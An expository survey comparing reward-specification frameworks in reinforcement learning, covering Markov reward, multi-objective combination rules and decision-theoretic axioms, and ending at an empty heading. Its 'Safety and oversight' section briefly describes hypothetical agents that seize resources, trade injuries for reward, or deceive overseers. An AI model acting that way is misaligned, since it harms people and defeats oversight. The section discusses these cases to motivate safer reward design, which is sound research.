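# Expressivity of multi-objective reinforcement learning compared with other reward-specification frameworks

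## Rewards, policies and what it means to express a preference

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to make its total reward large on average. The designer therefore uses the reward to specify the goal. For example, a designer who wants a robot to reach a door quickly might give it a reward of 1 for arriving and −0.01 for every step on the way, and the robot gets no other information about what the designer wants.

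Reinforcement learning (RL) usually specifies a goal as a single numerical reward at each step, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of these rewards over time. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that this format is enough for everything we mean by goals and purposes. Researchers have nonetheless developed other formats. In multi-objective RL, the agent receives several rewards at once, along with a rule for trading them off. A designer can also write the goal as a formula of temporal logic, use a small automaton to switch the reward function in response to events, score the long-run average reward instead of the discounted sum, or add a penalty on the policy itself. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen such frameworks.

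The frameworks differ in expressivity, which is roughly the range of preferences over behaviour that a designer can write down in them. Expressivity is separate from how well an algorithm can optimise an objective and how easily a person can find the right numbers for it. If a framework cannot express a preference, a better algorithm or a more careful designer will not help.

### Environments, policies and returns

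An environment has four parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s, and a probability distribution over starting states. This definition leaves out the reward so that we can compare what different kinds of objective can express in the same environment. An environment together with a reward function and a discount factor is a Markov decision process (MDP).

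A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state, and history-dependent if they may also depend on what happened earlier. The definitions and the example below use stationary policies, which common algorithms such as Q-learning produce.

Running a policy in an environment generates a trajectory, an infinite sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. The initial state, the transitions and the policy's actions can all be random, so one policy usually has many possible trajectories. The probability distribution over them is called the policy's trajectory lottery.

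A Markov reward is a function R(s, a, s′) that attaches a single number to each transition. The number depends on that transition and on nothing before it: the same move from the same state to the same next state earns the same amount on the first occasion and on the hundredth. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

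G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a trajectory with rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4, followed by zeros, has return G = 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916 = 4.016. The expected return of a policy, J(π), is the average of G over its trajectory lottery, and a Markov reward ranks policies by J(π) alone.

### Expected return is linear in visits

How much freedom does that leave a designer? The answer comes from rewriting J so that the policy and the reward stand apart from each other. The occupancy measure of a policy is a list with one entry for each transition. The entry m(s, a, s′) is the expected number of times the policy makes that transition, where a visit at time t counts as γᵗ of a visit:

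m(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The expected return then follows in two moves. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′) · R(s, a, s′),

where the inner sum runs over all transitions. And because R(s, a, s′) does not change with time or history, it comes out of the sum over t, leaving

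J(π) = Σ R(s, a, s′) · m(s, a, s′).

This is a dot product, which multiplies each transition's reward by the discounted visits to it and adds the results. The reward can be factored out of the sum over time only because it is Markov, meaning that it does not depend on earlier events.

Each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a space with one dimension per transition. A Markov reward defines a direction in that space and ranks policies by how far along it they lie. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so if one policy's occupancy measure is halfway between those of two others, its expected return is halfway between theirs, whatever the reward. Policies with the same occupancy measure, such as two that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, must tie.

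Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the linearity to find a reward function that produces a wanted ranking of policies in a finite environment, or to establish that none exists. They write each comparison between policies as a linear inequality in the unknown rewards and solve the inequalities with linear programming. They count visits to state-action pairs, whereas Subramani and colleagues count visits to transitions. The two counts are the same when each state-action pair leads to a single next state.

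### Several rewards, and where to combine them

In multi-objective RL, the reward function returns a vector of k numbers for each transition, one per objective. For a delivery van, the objectives might be speed and fuel saved. Applying the definitions above to each component gives each trajectory a vector of returns (G₁, …, Gₖ) and each policy a vector of expected returns (J₁, …, Jₖ). These vectors alone do not settle which policy is better, because one policy can do better on one objective and worse on another. The framework therefore needs a rule for comparing them, often a function f that turns the k numbers into one.

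Whether f is applied before or after averaging over chance matters a good deal. Outer combination applies f to the expected returns, giving f(J₁, …, Jₖ). Inner combination applies f to the returns of each trajectory and then averages, giving the expectation of f(G₁, …, Gₖ). The multi-objective literature calls the first "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and the second "expected scalarised returns" (ESR).

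A policy that returns (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability has expected returns of (5, 5). If f is the minimum, outer combination applies f to these averages and scores the policy 5. Inner combination applies f to each trajectory before averaging and scores it 0, because one objective always gets nothing. A second policy that always returns (4, 4) scores 4 under both methods, so outer combination ranks the first policy higher and inner combination ranks it lower.

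*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example of a similar reversal, in which f multiplies two objectives. One policy has 1.5 times the other's expected return on both objectives, so it wins under outer combination. But the product of its returns is zero on every run, so it loses under inner combination.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) ties the right choice between outer and inner combination to how often the situation repeats. Outer combination suits a company that processes many video-editing jobs a day, because it cares about average power use, throughput and delay. Inner combination suits a patient who goes through a course of treatment once and has to live with the outcome.

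The distinction disappears when f is a weighted sum, because the weighted sum of the averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Both equal the expected return of the single Markov reward w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. Replacing several rewards with this one is called linear scalarisation, and it shows that several rewards with fixed weights add nothing to what one reward can express. Mertens and colleagues also describe a third placement, in which f acts on the reward vector at every step, before summing over time. This may be a sensible way to penalise a dangerous combination at a single moment, but it still produces one number per transition, which is an ordinary Markov reward even when f is nonlinear.

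In practice, the designer may not know f in advance. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows for this case, where the agent may have to find a set of policies, each best under some version of f. Questions about expressivity take f as fixed, because a set of candidate policies is not a ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept any rule that turns the expected returns into a complete ranking, even if it doesn't produce a number. One of their examples is the lexicographic rule, which ranks policies by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties.

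### Policy orderings and expressivity

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use a distinction from linguistics to make "expressing a preference" more precise. They argue that reward numbers are syntax, and that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. The meaning of a reward function is the preference over policies that it induces, so two functions that induce the same preference mean the same thing. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking of policies because it doubles every expected return. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the ranking, because it raises every policy's expected return by c/(1 − γ), or 10c at a discount of 0.9.

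A policy ordering ranks all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. It is complete, meaning that any two policies can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if policy π₁ ranks no lower than π₂, and π₂ no lower than π₃, then π₁ ranks no lower than π₃. In a given environment, each way of specifying a framework's components (the reward numbers, the discount factor, the function f) yields one policy ordering, and the framework's expressivity is the set of orderings it can produce.

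Subramani and colleagues use these sets to compare frameworks. Framework X is at least as expressive as framework Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every policy ordering that Y can. The usual proof converts any Y objective into an X objective with the same ranking. Outer combination, for example, is at least as expressive as Markov reward because it can use a single reward and let f return its input unchanged. To disprove the relation, it is enough to find one environment and one ordering there that Y can produce but X cannot. Two frameworks can also each produce some ordering that the other cannot, in which case neither is more expressive.

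Some other tests of expression require only that the right policy score highest, or that a set of acceptable policies score above the rest. Requiring the objective to match the whole ordering of policies is the most demanding test. Skalse and Abate prefer it because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the objective also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### A preference that no Markov reward can express

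Abel and colleagues introduced the standard counterexample, which later papers have reused. It has two states, left and right, and two actions, A and B. The agent starts on the left, and either action moves it to the other state, so it alternates between the two for ever. For example, the agent could be a cleaning robot that visits two rooms in turn and can sweep or mop in each. Its owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and does not mind which is which.

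A deterministic stationary policy picks one action for each state, so there are four policies. AB is the policy that takes A on the left and B on the right, and the other three are named the same way. The owner ranks AB and BA above AA and BB.

Let γ be 0.9. The agent is on the left at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its discounted visits there come to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.263. It is on the right at times 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives 0.9/0.19, or about 4.737. The two add up to 10, as they must. The policy decides only which action these visits go to:

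| Policy | A on the left | B on the left | A on the right | B on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 |
| BA | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 |
| **AB + BA** | 5.263 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 4.737 |
| AA | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 |
| **AA + BB** | 5.263 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 4.737 |

The two sums are identical. Since expected return is the dot product of the reward with these rows, it follows for every Markov reward that

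J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB).

If AB and BA both scored higher than AA and BB, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can produce the owner's ranking.

The same conflict appears in the individual rewards. AB and AA agree on the left and differ on the right, so ranking AB above AA requires B to have a higher reward than A on the right. BA and BB also agree on the left, and ranking BA above BB requires A to have a higher reward than B on the right. The owner wants the better action in one room to depend on what the robot does in the other, but a Markov reward for the right-hand room cannot depend on its action in the left-hand room.

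Geometrically, the four policies are the corners of a rectangle in the space of occupancy measures, with AB and BA at the ends of one diagonal and AA and BB at the ends of the other. The diagonals cross at the policy that chooses A or B with equal probability in each state. This policy's expected return equals the average return of either pair, so the policies in one pair cannot both have higher expected returns than both policies in the other.

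A Markov reward can produce eight of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties. In those eight, the best and worst policies are either AA and BB or AB and BA, in either order, and the other two fall between them. For example, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B in both states gives AA a value of 10, AB 5.263, BA 4.737 and BB 0.

The impossibility holds at any other discount factor, because the visits become 1/(1 − γ²) and γ/(1 − γ²) and the two sums still match. It also holds when the agent starts in a random state, as in Subramani and colleagues' version, which makes the visits 5 and 5. Abel and colleagues state that no choice of transition function would make the ranking expressible either. They also give a less artificial example of the same problem, a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, with any of the four directions acceptable. No Markov reward puts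 those four policies above all the others.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows, with the same two states and discount, that a non-linear rule can express the owner's preference. Action A gives a reward of (0, 0) and action B gives (1, −1). A policy is acceptable if its expected returns are at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. AA has expected returns of (0, 0), which miss the first threshold, and BB has (10, −10), which miss the second. AB has (4.737, −4.737) and BA has (5.263, −5.263), so both are acceptable. In the terms used above, this rule is an outer combination, with f equal to 1 when the expected returns meet both thresholds and 0 otherwise.

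Miura's second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so the two thresholds together require the discounted number of uses of B to lie between 2 and 8. One reward would have been enough if the rule applied to its average were nonlinear. Subramani and colleagues use a single reward, which is −1 for choosing A on the left or B on the right and +1 for the other two choices. With their random start, AB and BA have expected returns of −10 and 10, while AA and BB both have 0. Taking the absolute value of the expected return ranks AB and BA equally at 10, above AA and BB.

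## The case that one scalar reward is enough

Most of the field assumes that a scalar (single-number) reward is the right format for a goal, even though no Markov reward can produce the ranking that the cleaning robot's owner wants. This assumption is Sutton's reward hypothesis. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this definition and Sutton's hypothesis together imply that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

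### What a single number can carry

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising one reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, planning and the other abilities we call intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. The paper distinguishes this claim about where abilities come from from the reward hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can represent. But the proposal would be of little use if rewards could represent only a few goals, so the paper also says that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

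The weighted combinations are the linear scalarisation described earlier. The discount factor handles trade-offs over time. A reward of 10 that arrives in three steps is worth 7.29 now if γ is 0.9, but only 1.25 if γ is 0.5, so an agent with the lower discount factor would rather take a reward of 2 immediately. A scalar reward can also express risk aversion. Suppose an agent earns money during an episode and receives its only reward at the end, equal to the square root of its total. A guaranteed total of 49 gives a reward of 7. A coin toss between 0 and 100 gives an average reward of 5, so the agent takes the guaranteed 49 even though the toss pays slightly more money on average.

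The risk example works only if the final reward can depend on everything the agent has earned. Silver and colleagues allow this because their environment can respond to the whole history, but such a reward is Markov only if the state includes a running total of the agent's earnings. They also let people supply the reward, through a thumbs-up or a questionnaire, which covers goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

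They also argue that general methods beat special ones. In their view, a solution to a specialised problem, such as multi-objective learning or risk-sensitive objectives, usually does not carry over to other problems, whereas a solution to the general problem also solves its special cases. Their main example is the game of Go. Early Go researchers studied openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective. The program AlphaZero learned all of these skills together from one reward, which was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The same method then worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi.

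AlphaZero is good evidence that one simple goal can produce many abilities, but weaker evidence that every goal can be expressed as one number, because the result of a board game is already a single number. The argument from generality also assumes that the scalar problem is the general one. A multi-objective problem with fixed weights is a special case of the scalar problem, but a scalar problem is also a multi-objective problem with only one reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is a direct reply in defence of using several rewards.

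A single reward is always enough if the goal is only for the agent to follow one particular deterministic stationary policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. With AB as the cleaning robot's target policy, this reward gives AB an expected return of 10, AA about 0.53, BB about −0.53 and BA −10. The robot behaves acceptably, but the reward ranks BA last even though BA is just as acceptable as AB. Supporters of a single reward need a stronger argument to defend it as a way of ranking all behaviour, and they have found one in decision theory.

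### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked when a person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the average of some number. They worked with lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, such as the trajectory lotteries that policies produce. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

- **Completeness.** As in a policy ordering, any two lotteries can be compared. Ties are fine, but refusing to compare is not.
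- **Transitivity.** This also carries over from policy orderings, and it rules out preferences that run in a circle.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
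- **Continuity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Independence is the least obvious of these, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give this argument for it. Suppose the coin has landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the person gets chocolate whichever coin they chose. If it shows heads, they get the apple or the banana, and they prefer the apple. So they have a reason to choose the apple coin and no reason against it.

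The theorem is that a preference satisfies these four axioms if and only if each trajectory can be given a utility so that one lottery is preferred to another exactly when its average utility is higher. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The proof constructs these utilities by assigning 1 to the best trajectory and 0 to the worst. By continuity, any other trajectory is as good as some gamble between those two. Its utility is the gamble's chance of yielding the best trajectory, so a 70% chance means a utility of 0.7. By independence, replacing each trajectory in a lottery with its equivalent gamble leaves the lottery equally good. A lottery with equal chances of trajectories worth 0.7 and 0.2 is therefore as good as a gamble with a 45% chance of the best trajectory, which matches the lottery's average utility of 0.45.

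### From utilities to a Markov reward

The theorem gives a utility for each whole trajectory, whereas a reward is a number for each step. If the reward may depend on history, each transition's reward can be the change it makes in the utility of the trajectory so far. These rewards add up to the trajectory's utility, so the four axioms already guarantee a scalar reward, though possibly one that depends on history.

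This reward may be of little use, because it can be different after every possible history. After 20 steps, the cleaning robot has 2²⁰ possible trajectories, or about a million, and its designer might need to specify a separate utility for each, while a Markov reward for the same environment consists of four numbers. The robot might also have to remember everything it had done.

Bowling and colleagues found what a preference must satisfy for a Markov reward to exist. They add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting a transition t before each of two lotteries, X and Y, multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on t, but it must be the same for every X and Y.

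Since a preference contains no numbers, the authors have to state this without mentioning differences in value. They do so with an indifference between two mixtures:

- t then X with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise Y
- t then Y with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise X

For example, let X have utility 10 and Y utility 4, and let t have a reward of 3 and a factor γ(t) of 0.5. Then t followed by X is worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and t followed by Y is worth 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, so the difference shrinks from 6 to 3. With mixture probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the first mixture is worth 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 4 = 6.67 and the second is worth 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.67, so the agent is indifferent, as the axiom requires.

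Suppose a fair coin decides which of two futures the agent will have, and one of the futures must begin with an extra step t. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which future gets the extra step, even if it much prefers one future to the other.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

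u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every continuation h, with lotteries ranked by their average utility. The proof from the axioms is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. Now apply the fifth axiom with h as X and the empty history as Y, and multiply through by 1 + γ(t). The left side becomes u(t then h) and the right side becomes r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Repeating the step along a trajectory gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, which is the usual discounted sum except that each transition brings its own discount. The authors have also checked the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

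An algorithm can recover the rewards and discounts from the preferences. It needs only the utilities of histories of one or two steps, which it finds by searching for break-even gambles. If a step t has utility 3 on its own and 4.5 when done twice, its discount is 4.5/3 − 1 = 0.5. The theorem also applies when the preferences belong to a designer who observes different things from the agent, which is the usual situation in practice.

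The cleaning robot's owner violates the fifth axiom because the owner's preference in the right-hand room reverses depending on what the robot did in the left-hand one, and a discount can shrink a difference in value but cannot reverse it.

### Memorylessness, additivity and dynamic consistency

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had arrived at almost the same equation from a more intuitive axiom, which they call memorylessness. It requires that the past never change the ranking of possible futures, so X is at least as good as Y exactly when t followed by X is at least as good as t followed by Y. Utilities that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. The utility of t followed by X must therefore equal the utility of X multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The constant is the reward for t, and the multiplier acts as a discount, though it may be greater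 than 1.

Memoryless preferences can still be surprising. Suppose a traveller chooses between a scenic route with a reward of 2 and a dull one with a reward of 1, and then between dinners worth 10 and 8. The scenic route is so tiring that it multiplies the value of whatever follows by 0.1, while the dull route has a multiplier of 1. The traveller prefers the scenic route on its own, and prefers the better dinner after either route. Yet the traveller prefers the dull route with the worse dinner, worth 1 + 8 = 9, to the scenic route with the better dinner, worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.

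A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out. It lets a designer evaluate each part of a trajectory separately, and it holds exactly when every multiplier is 1, so that utility is the sum of rewards. Ordinary discounting can still be represented in the environment, since a discount of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance that the interaction ends after each step. Under a still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, only the starting and final states matter. This suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics.

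Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a similar equation three years earlier by ranking pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of trajectories. Pitis chose these pairs because a trajectory does not show what the agent risked. If the agent nearly entered a dangerous region and was lucky, the trajectory does not show how it would have behaved there. Pitis assumes that preferences over the pairs do not depend on the history before the starting state, and adds three axioms to the four classical ones. Policies that produce identical behaviour must tie. The agent must rank its plans in the same way just before an action as just after it (dynamic consistency). Events far enough in the future must make almost no difference (horizon continuity).

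| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Added to the four axioms | Multiplier on future utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Pairs of a state and a policy | Ties for identical behaviour, dynamic consistency, horizon continuity | Any positive number for each state and action, with discounting in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, memorylessness | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Any positive number for each transition |
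| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, additivity | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Additivity | Always 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 for each transition |

Three groups reached nearly the same equation from different starting points, which is a strong argument for its form. But in every version except the one that assumes additivity, the discount may vary between transitions. The standard MDP has a fixed discount, and Pitis knew of no study that derived it directly from general principles of rationality.

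### What a fixed discount cannot match

Pitis shows the difference with a walker on the side of a cliff. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can follow one for ever or climb down one level at a time, but cannot climb back up. The designer assigns a utility to each plan, and the last column of the table shows what happens with a Markov reward and a fixed discount of 0.9:

| Plan | Intended utility | Value at a fixed discount of 0.9 |
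|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path, go down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path for one step, then down | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, go down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

The first five plans determine the rewards. A step along the middle path followed by the descent worth 80 should have a value of 70, so the step's reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. By the same reasoning, a step along the high path must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeating a step forever multiplies its reward by 10, which gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one. The high path's value is therefore 10 lower than the middle path's, although the designer wanted it to be 50 higher.

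Choosing a different fixed discount does not help. The two rewards become 70 − 80γ and 60 − 70γ, which differ by 10(1 − γ). Over an infinite walk, discounting multiplies this difference by 1/(1 − γ), so the middle path's return is always higher by exactly 10.

With variable discounts, one scalar reward can match all seven utilities. A step along the high path gets a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, so staying on it forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 and leaving after one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A step along the middle path gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, so staying on it forever is worth 0 and leaving after one step is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70.

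Pitis also allows discounts above 1, which some economists had ruled out because repeating such a step forever could make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that the endless repetition may never happen. Suppose a walker on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path, where the best plan is worth 80. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, the utility U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U is 182.5. The utility is finite because the walker is almost certain to trip eventually.

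A defender of the fixed discount can answer that the best plans in the table all have the right values. Pitis proves in general that, for any fixed discount below 1, some Markov reward makes the truly optimal policy optimal and gives it the right value in every state, so the errors affect only worse policies. Pitis still considers these errors potentially serious, because an agent facing a hard enough problem may never find the optimal policy and will have to choose among imperfect ones.

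### What a Markov reward buys

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if the axioms hold and every policy has a well-defined value, there is an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Their reasoning is that the agent's history adds a fixed amount of utility and multiplies the utility of everything that follows by a positive number. Neither affects which continuation is best, so the agent can act as if it had just started. The policy does not need to randomise either, since a random choice between actions is worth the average of their values, which is never more than the value of the best one.

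The same structure leads to the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of a state, V(s), as the best that the agent can achieve from there:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γ(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

On the cliff, with variable discounts, the value V of the low path satisfies V = 10 + 0.9V, so V = 100. From the middle path, going down immediately is worth −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, and taking one more step before going down is worth 70, so the value is 80. From the high path, going down immediately is worth −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70, and delaying by a step is worth 60, so the value is 70. These few calculations show that the best policy is to go down whenever possible, without comparing every possible walk.

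The computation saved grows quickly with the number of states. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic stationary policies, about a million, but only 10 Bellman equations. Dynamic programming solves these equations by updating each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, and learning algorithms such as Q-learning approximate the same updates from experience. Abel and Ho argue that much of the history of rewards has more to do with this kind of computational convenience than with expressivity. In their comparison, however, average-reward, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives also support dynamic programming, and they express more than Markov rewards.

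### Conditions, not a verdict

Bowling and colleagues set out to list everything the reward hypothesis takes for granted, without concluding whether it is true or false. Some of these assumptions concern what the hypothesis means. One is that a goal is a preference between lotteries over histories, and another is that one policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good at every history length beyond some point. On this reading, policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches must tie, as they do under any Markov reward. Abel and Ho call this way of comparing policies natural but "just one choice", and leave open which axioms a goal ought to satisfy.

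The rest of the list is the five axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress that designers who write down a Markov reward commit their goal to all five, often without noticing. Completeness, for instance, rules out any goal that treats happiness and justice as incomparable. They advise designers to keep using rewards, but to know which goals rewards rule out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

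Because the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, a goal that no Markov reward can express must violate at least one of the five, under the paper's interpretation of the hypothesis. A critic of scalar reward therefore has to argue that such a goal is still reasonable. A defender can reply that the goal is confused or that the state leaves out something the agent should remember.

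## The case for several rewards combined non-linearly

Vamplew and colleagues agree that maximising reward can produce some intelligent abilities, such as learning and imitation, but they object to representing reward as a single number. An animal has to deal with hunger, thirst and pain, and a self-driving car has to keep down travel time, energy use and the risk of injuring people. A scalar reward can represent only one of these goals or some combination of them. Richard Sutton has taken the opposite view. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after they gave a talk in 2015, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

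### What a fixed weighted sum discards

Suppose a designer scores a delivery van on speed and fuel saved, with a weight of 0.5 on each. Three policies have expected returns of (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10). The weighted sum is 5 for all of them, so an agent that receives only the sum cannot tell them apart. If fuel becomes expensive and the designer changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the policies are worth 2, 5 and 8. An agent that had learned the two returns separately could calculate these values immediately, but one that had learned only the sum would need new experience.

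Vamplew and colleagues expect such changes to be common, because people disagree about ethics and their priorities shift. They want agents to learn in advance a good policy for every trade-off that people might later choose, an approach called multi-policy learning. They concede that a scalar agent with a model of its environment can keep that model when the reward changes. But the agent still has to observe the new reward many times, and it performs badly in the meantime.

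Proponents of scalar rewards respond that the reward itself can adapt. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a 2025 passage in which David Silver and Sutton suggested that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with both its user and its environment. This would let users steer the agent. But if the agent receives only the network's final number, it has no separate record of speed and fuel to use when the user's priorities change.

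The van example supports keeping the rewards separate, but it does not by itself justify combining them non-linearly. A weighted sum was the right rule both before and after the price of fuel rose, and only the weights changed.

### Utilities that no weights capture

The argument for non-linear rules is that the value of one more unit of something often depends on how much of it the agent already has. A driver who needs 20 litres of fuel to get home gains a lot from the twentieth litre and little from the fiftieth, but a weighted sum values every litre equally. Vamplew and colleagues add that no weights can represent a lexicographic preference, and that in some environments the best compromise is a policy that no weights would select.

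A designer can keep the reward scalar by computing the non-linear utility outside the agent and giving the agent the result as a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues apply this to an agent that must maximise one objective as long as another reaches a threshold. The designer has to withhold the reward until the episode ends, because a total that has passed the threshold may later fall back below it. The agent therefore receives zero reward until the last step, which slows learning. It also needs to know the running totals for the objectives, because its best action may depend on them. Vamplew and colleagues argue that if the designer is going to give the agent those totals anyway, the agent might as well learn from them directly.

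Giving the agent one number per episode slows learning, and it also limits what the reward can express, because it allows only inner combination. A rail operator who wants the average delay to be under five minutes needs outer combination. A train that is on time for half its trips and eight minutes late for the rest meets that target, but a reward for each trip less than five minutes late would count half its trips as failures.

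Vamplew and colleagues also find support in biology. Evolution may select for reproduction alone, but animals pursue food, water, social contact and sex separately. Salt intake alone involves several signals, from taste receptors to sensors of blood concentration. The brain also values food more when an animal is hungry, which they take as evidence against a single objective. This evidence is weaker, because a Markov reward can already make food worth more to a hungry animal if hunger is part of the state.

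The paper accepts that a scalar agent might develop several internal rewards, much as evolution gave animals a taste for particular nutrients. But the agent would have to modify its own structure to do this, and the paper considers it more practical for designers to build in several rewards from the start.

### Safety and oversight

Silver and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources. Vamplew and colleagues would give the pebble collector further objectives for safety and ethics.

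If the designer adds these objectives to a scalar reward as penalties, the weighted sum lets gains in one objective make up for losses in another. Suppose a pebble adds 1 to the reward and an injury subtracts 1,000. The agent then gets more reward by injuring someone whenever this yields 1,001 extra pebbles. A larger penalty only raises the number of pebbles needed. With a floor on safety, no number of pebbles can make up for falling below it.

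In their work on agents that should avoid side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that, for some problems, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely was much harder and slower than tuning a multi-objective one. A designer with several rewards can still choose the wrong rewards or the wrong rule for combining them, but the essay argues that stating each objective separately makes mistakes less likely.

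Separate rewards also make it easier to find out what went wrong. With a scalar reward, the only explanation available for an agent's action is that it had the highest expected return. If a car tracks time and safety separately, its estimates could show that going left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone. Vamplew and colleagues base a review cycle on this. The agent learns policies for a range of trade-offs, a person or a utility function selects one, and an overseer reviews the results. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer selects another policy without retraining the agent. If the agent predicted the consequences wrongly, it needs more training, and if an objective was missing, the designers have to change the system.

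In unfamiliar situations, the agent might return the decision to a person. The paper's example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a person or shut down safely, though if the parrot flies straight into the production line, it may have to act first and report afterwards. The paper acknowledges that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers however many rewards it has. Multi-objective learning also generally needs more computation, and the amount grows with the number of objectives.

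Much of this case would hold even if the right rule for combining rewards were always a weighted sum, because explanations and quick adaptation require only that the rewards be kept separate. The claim about expressivity is that some reasonable rules are not weighted sums and that no single reward can replace them.

### The scalarisation theorem

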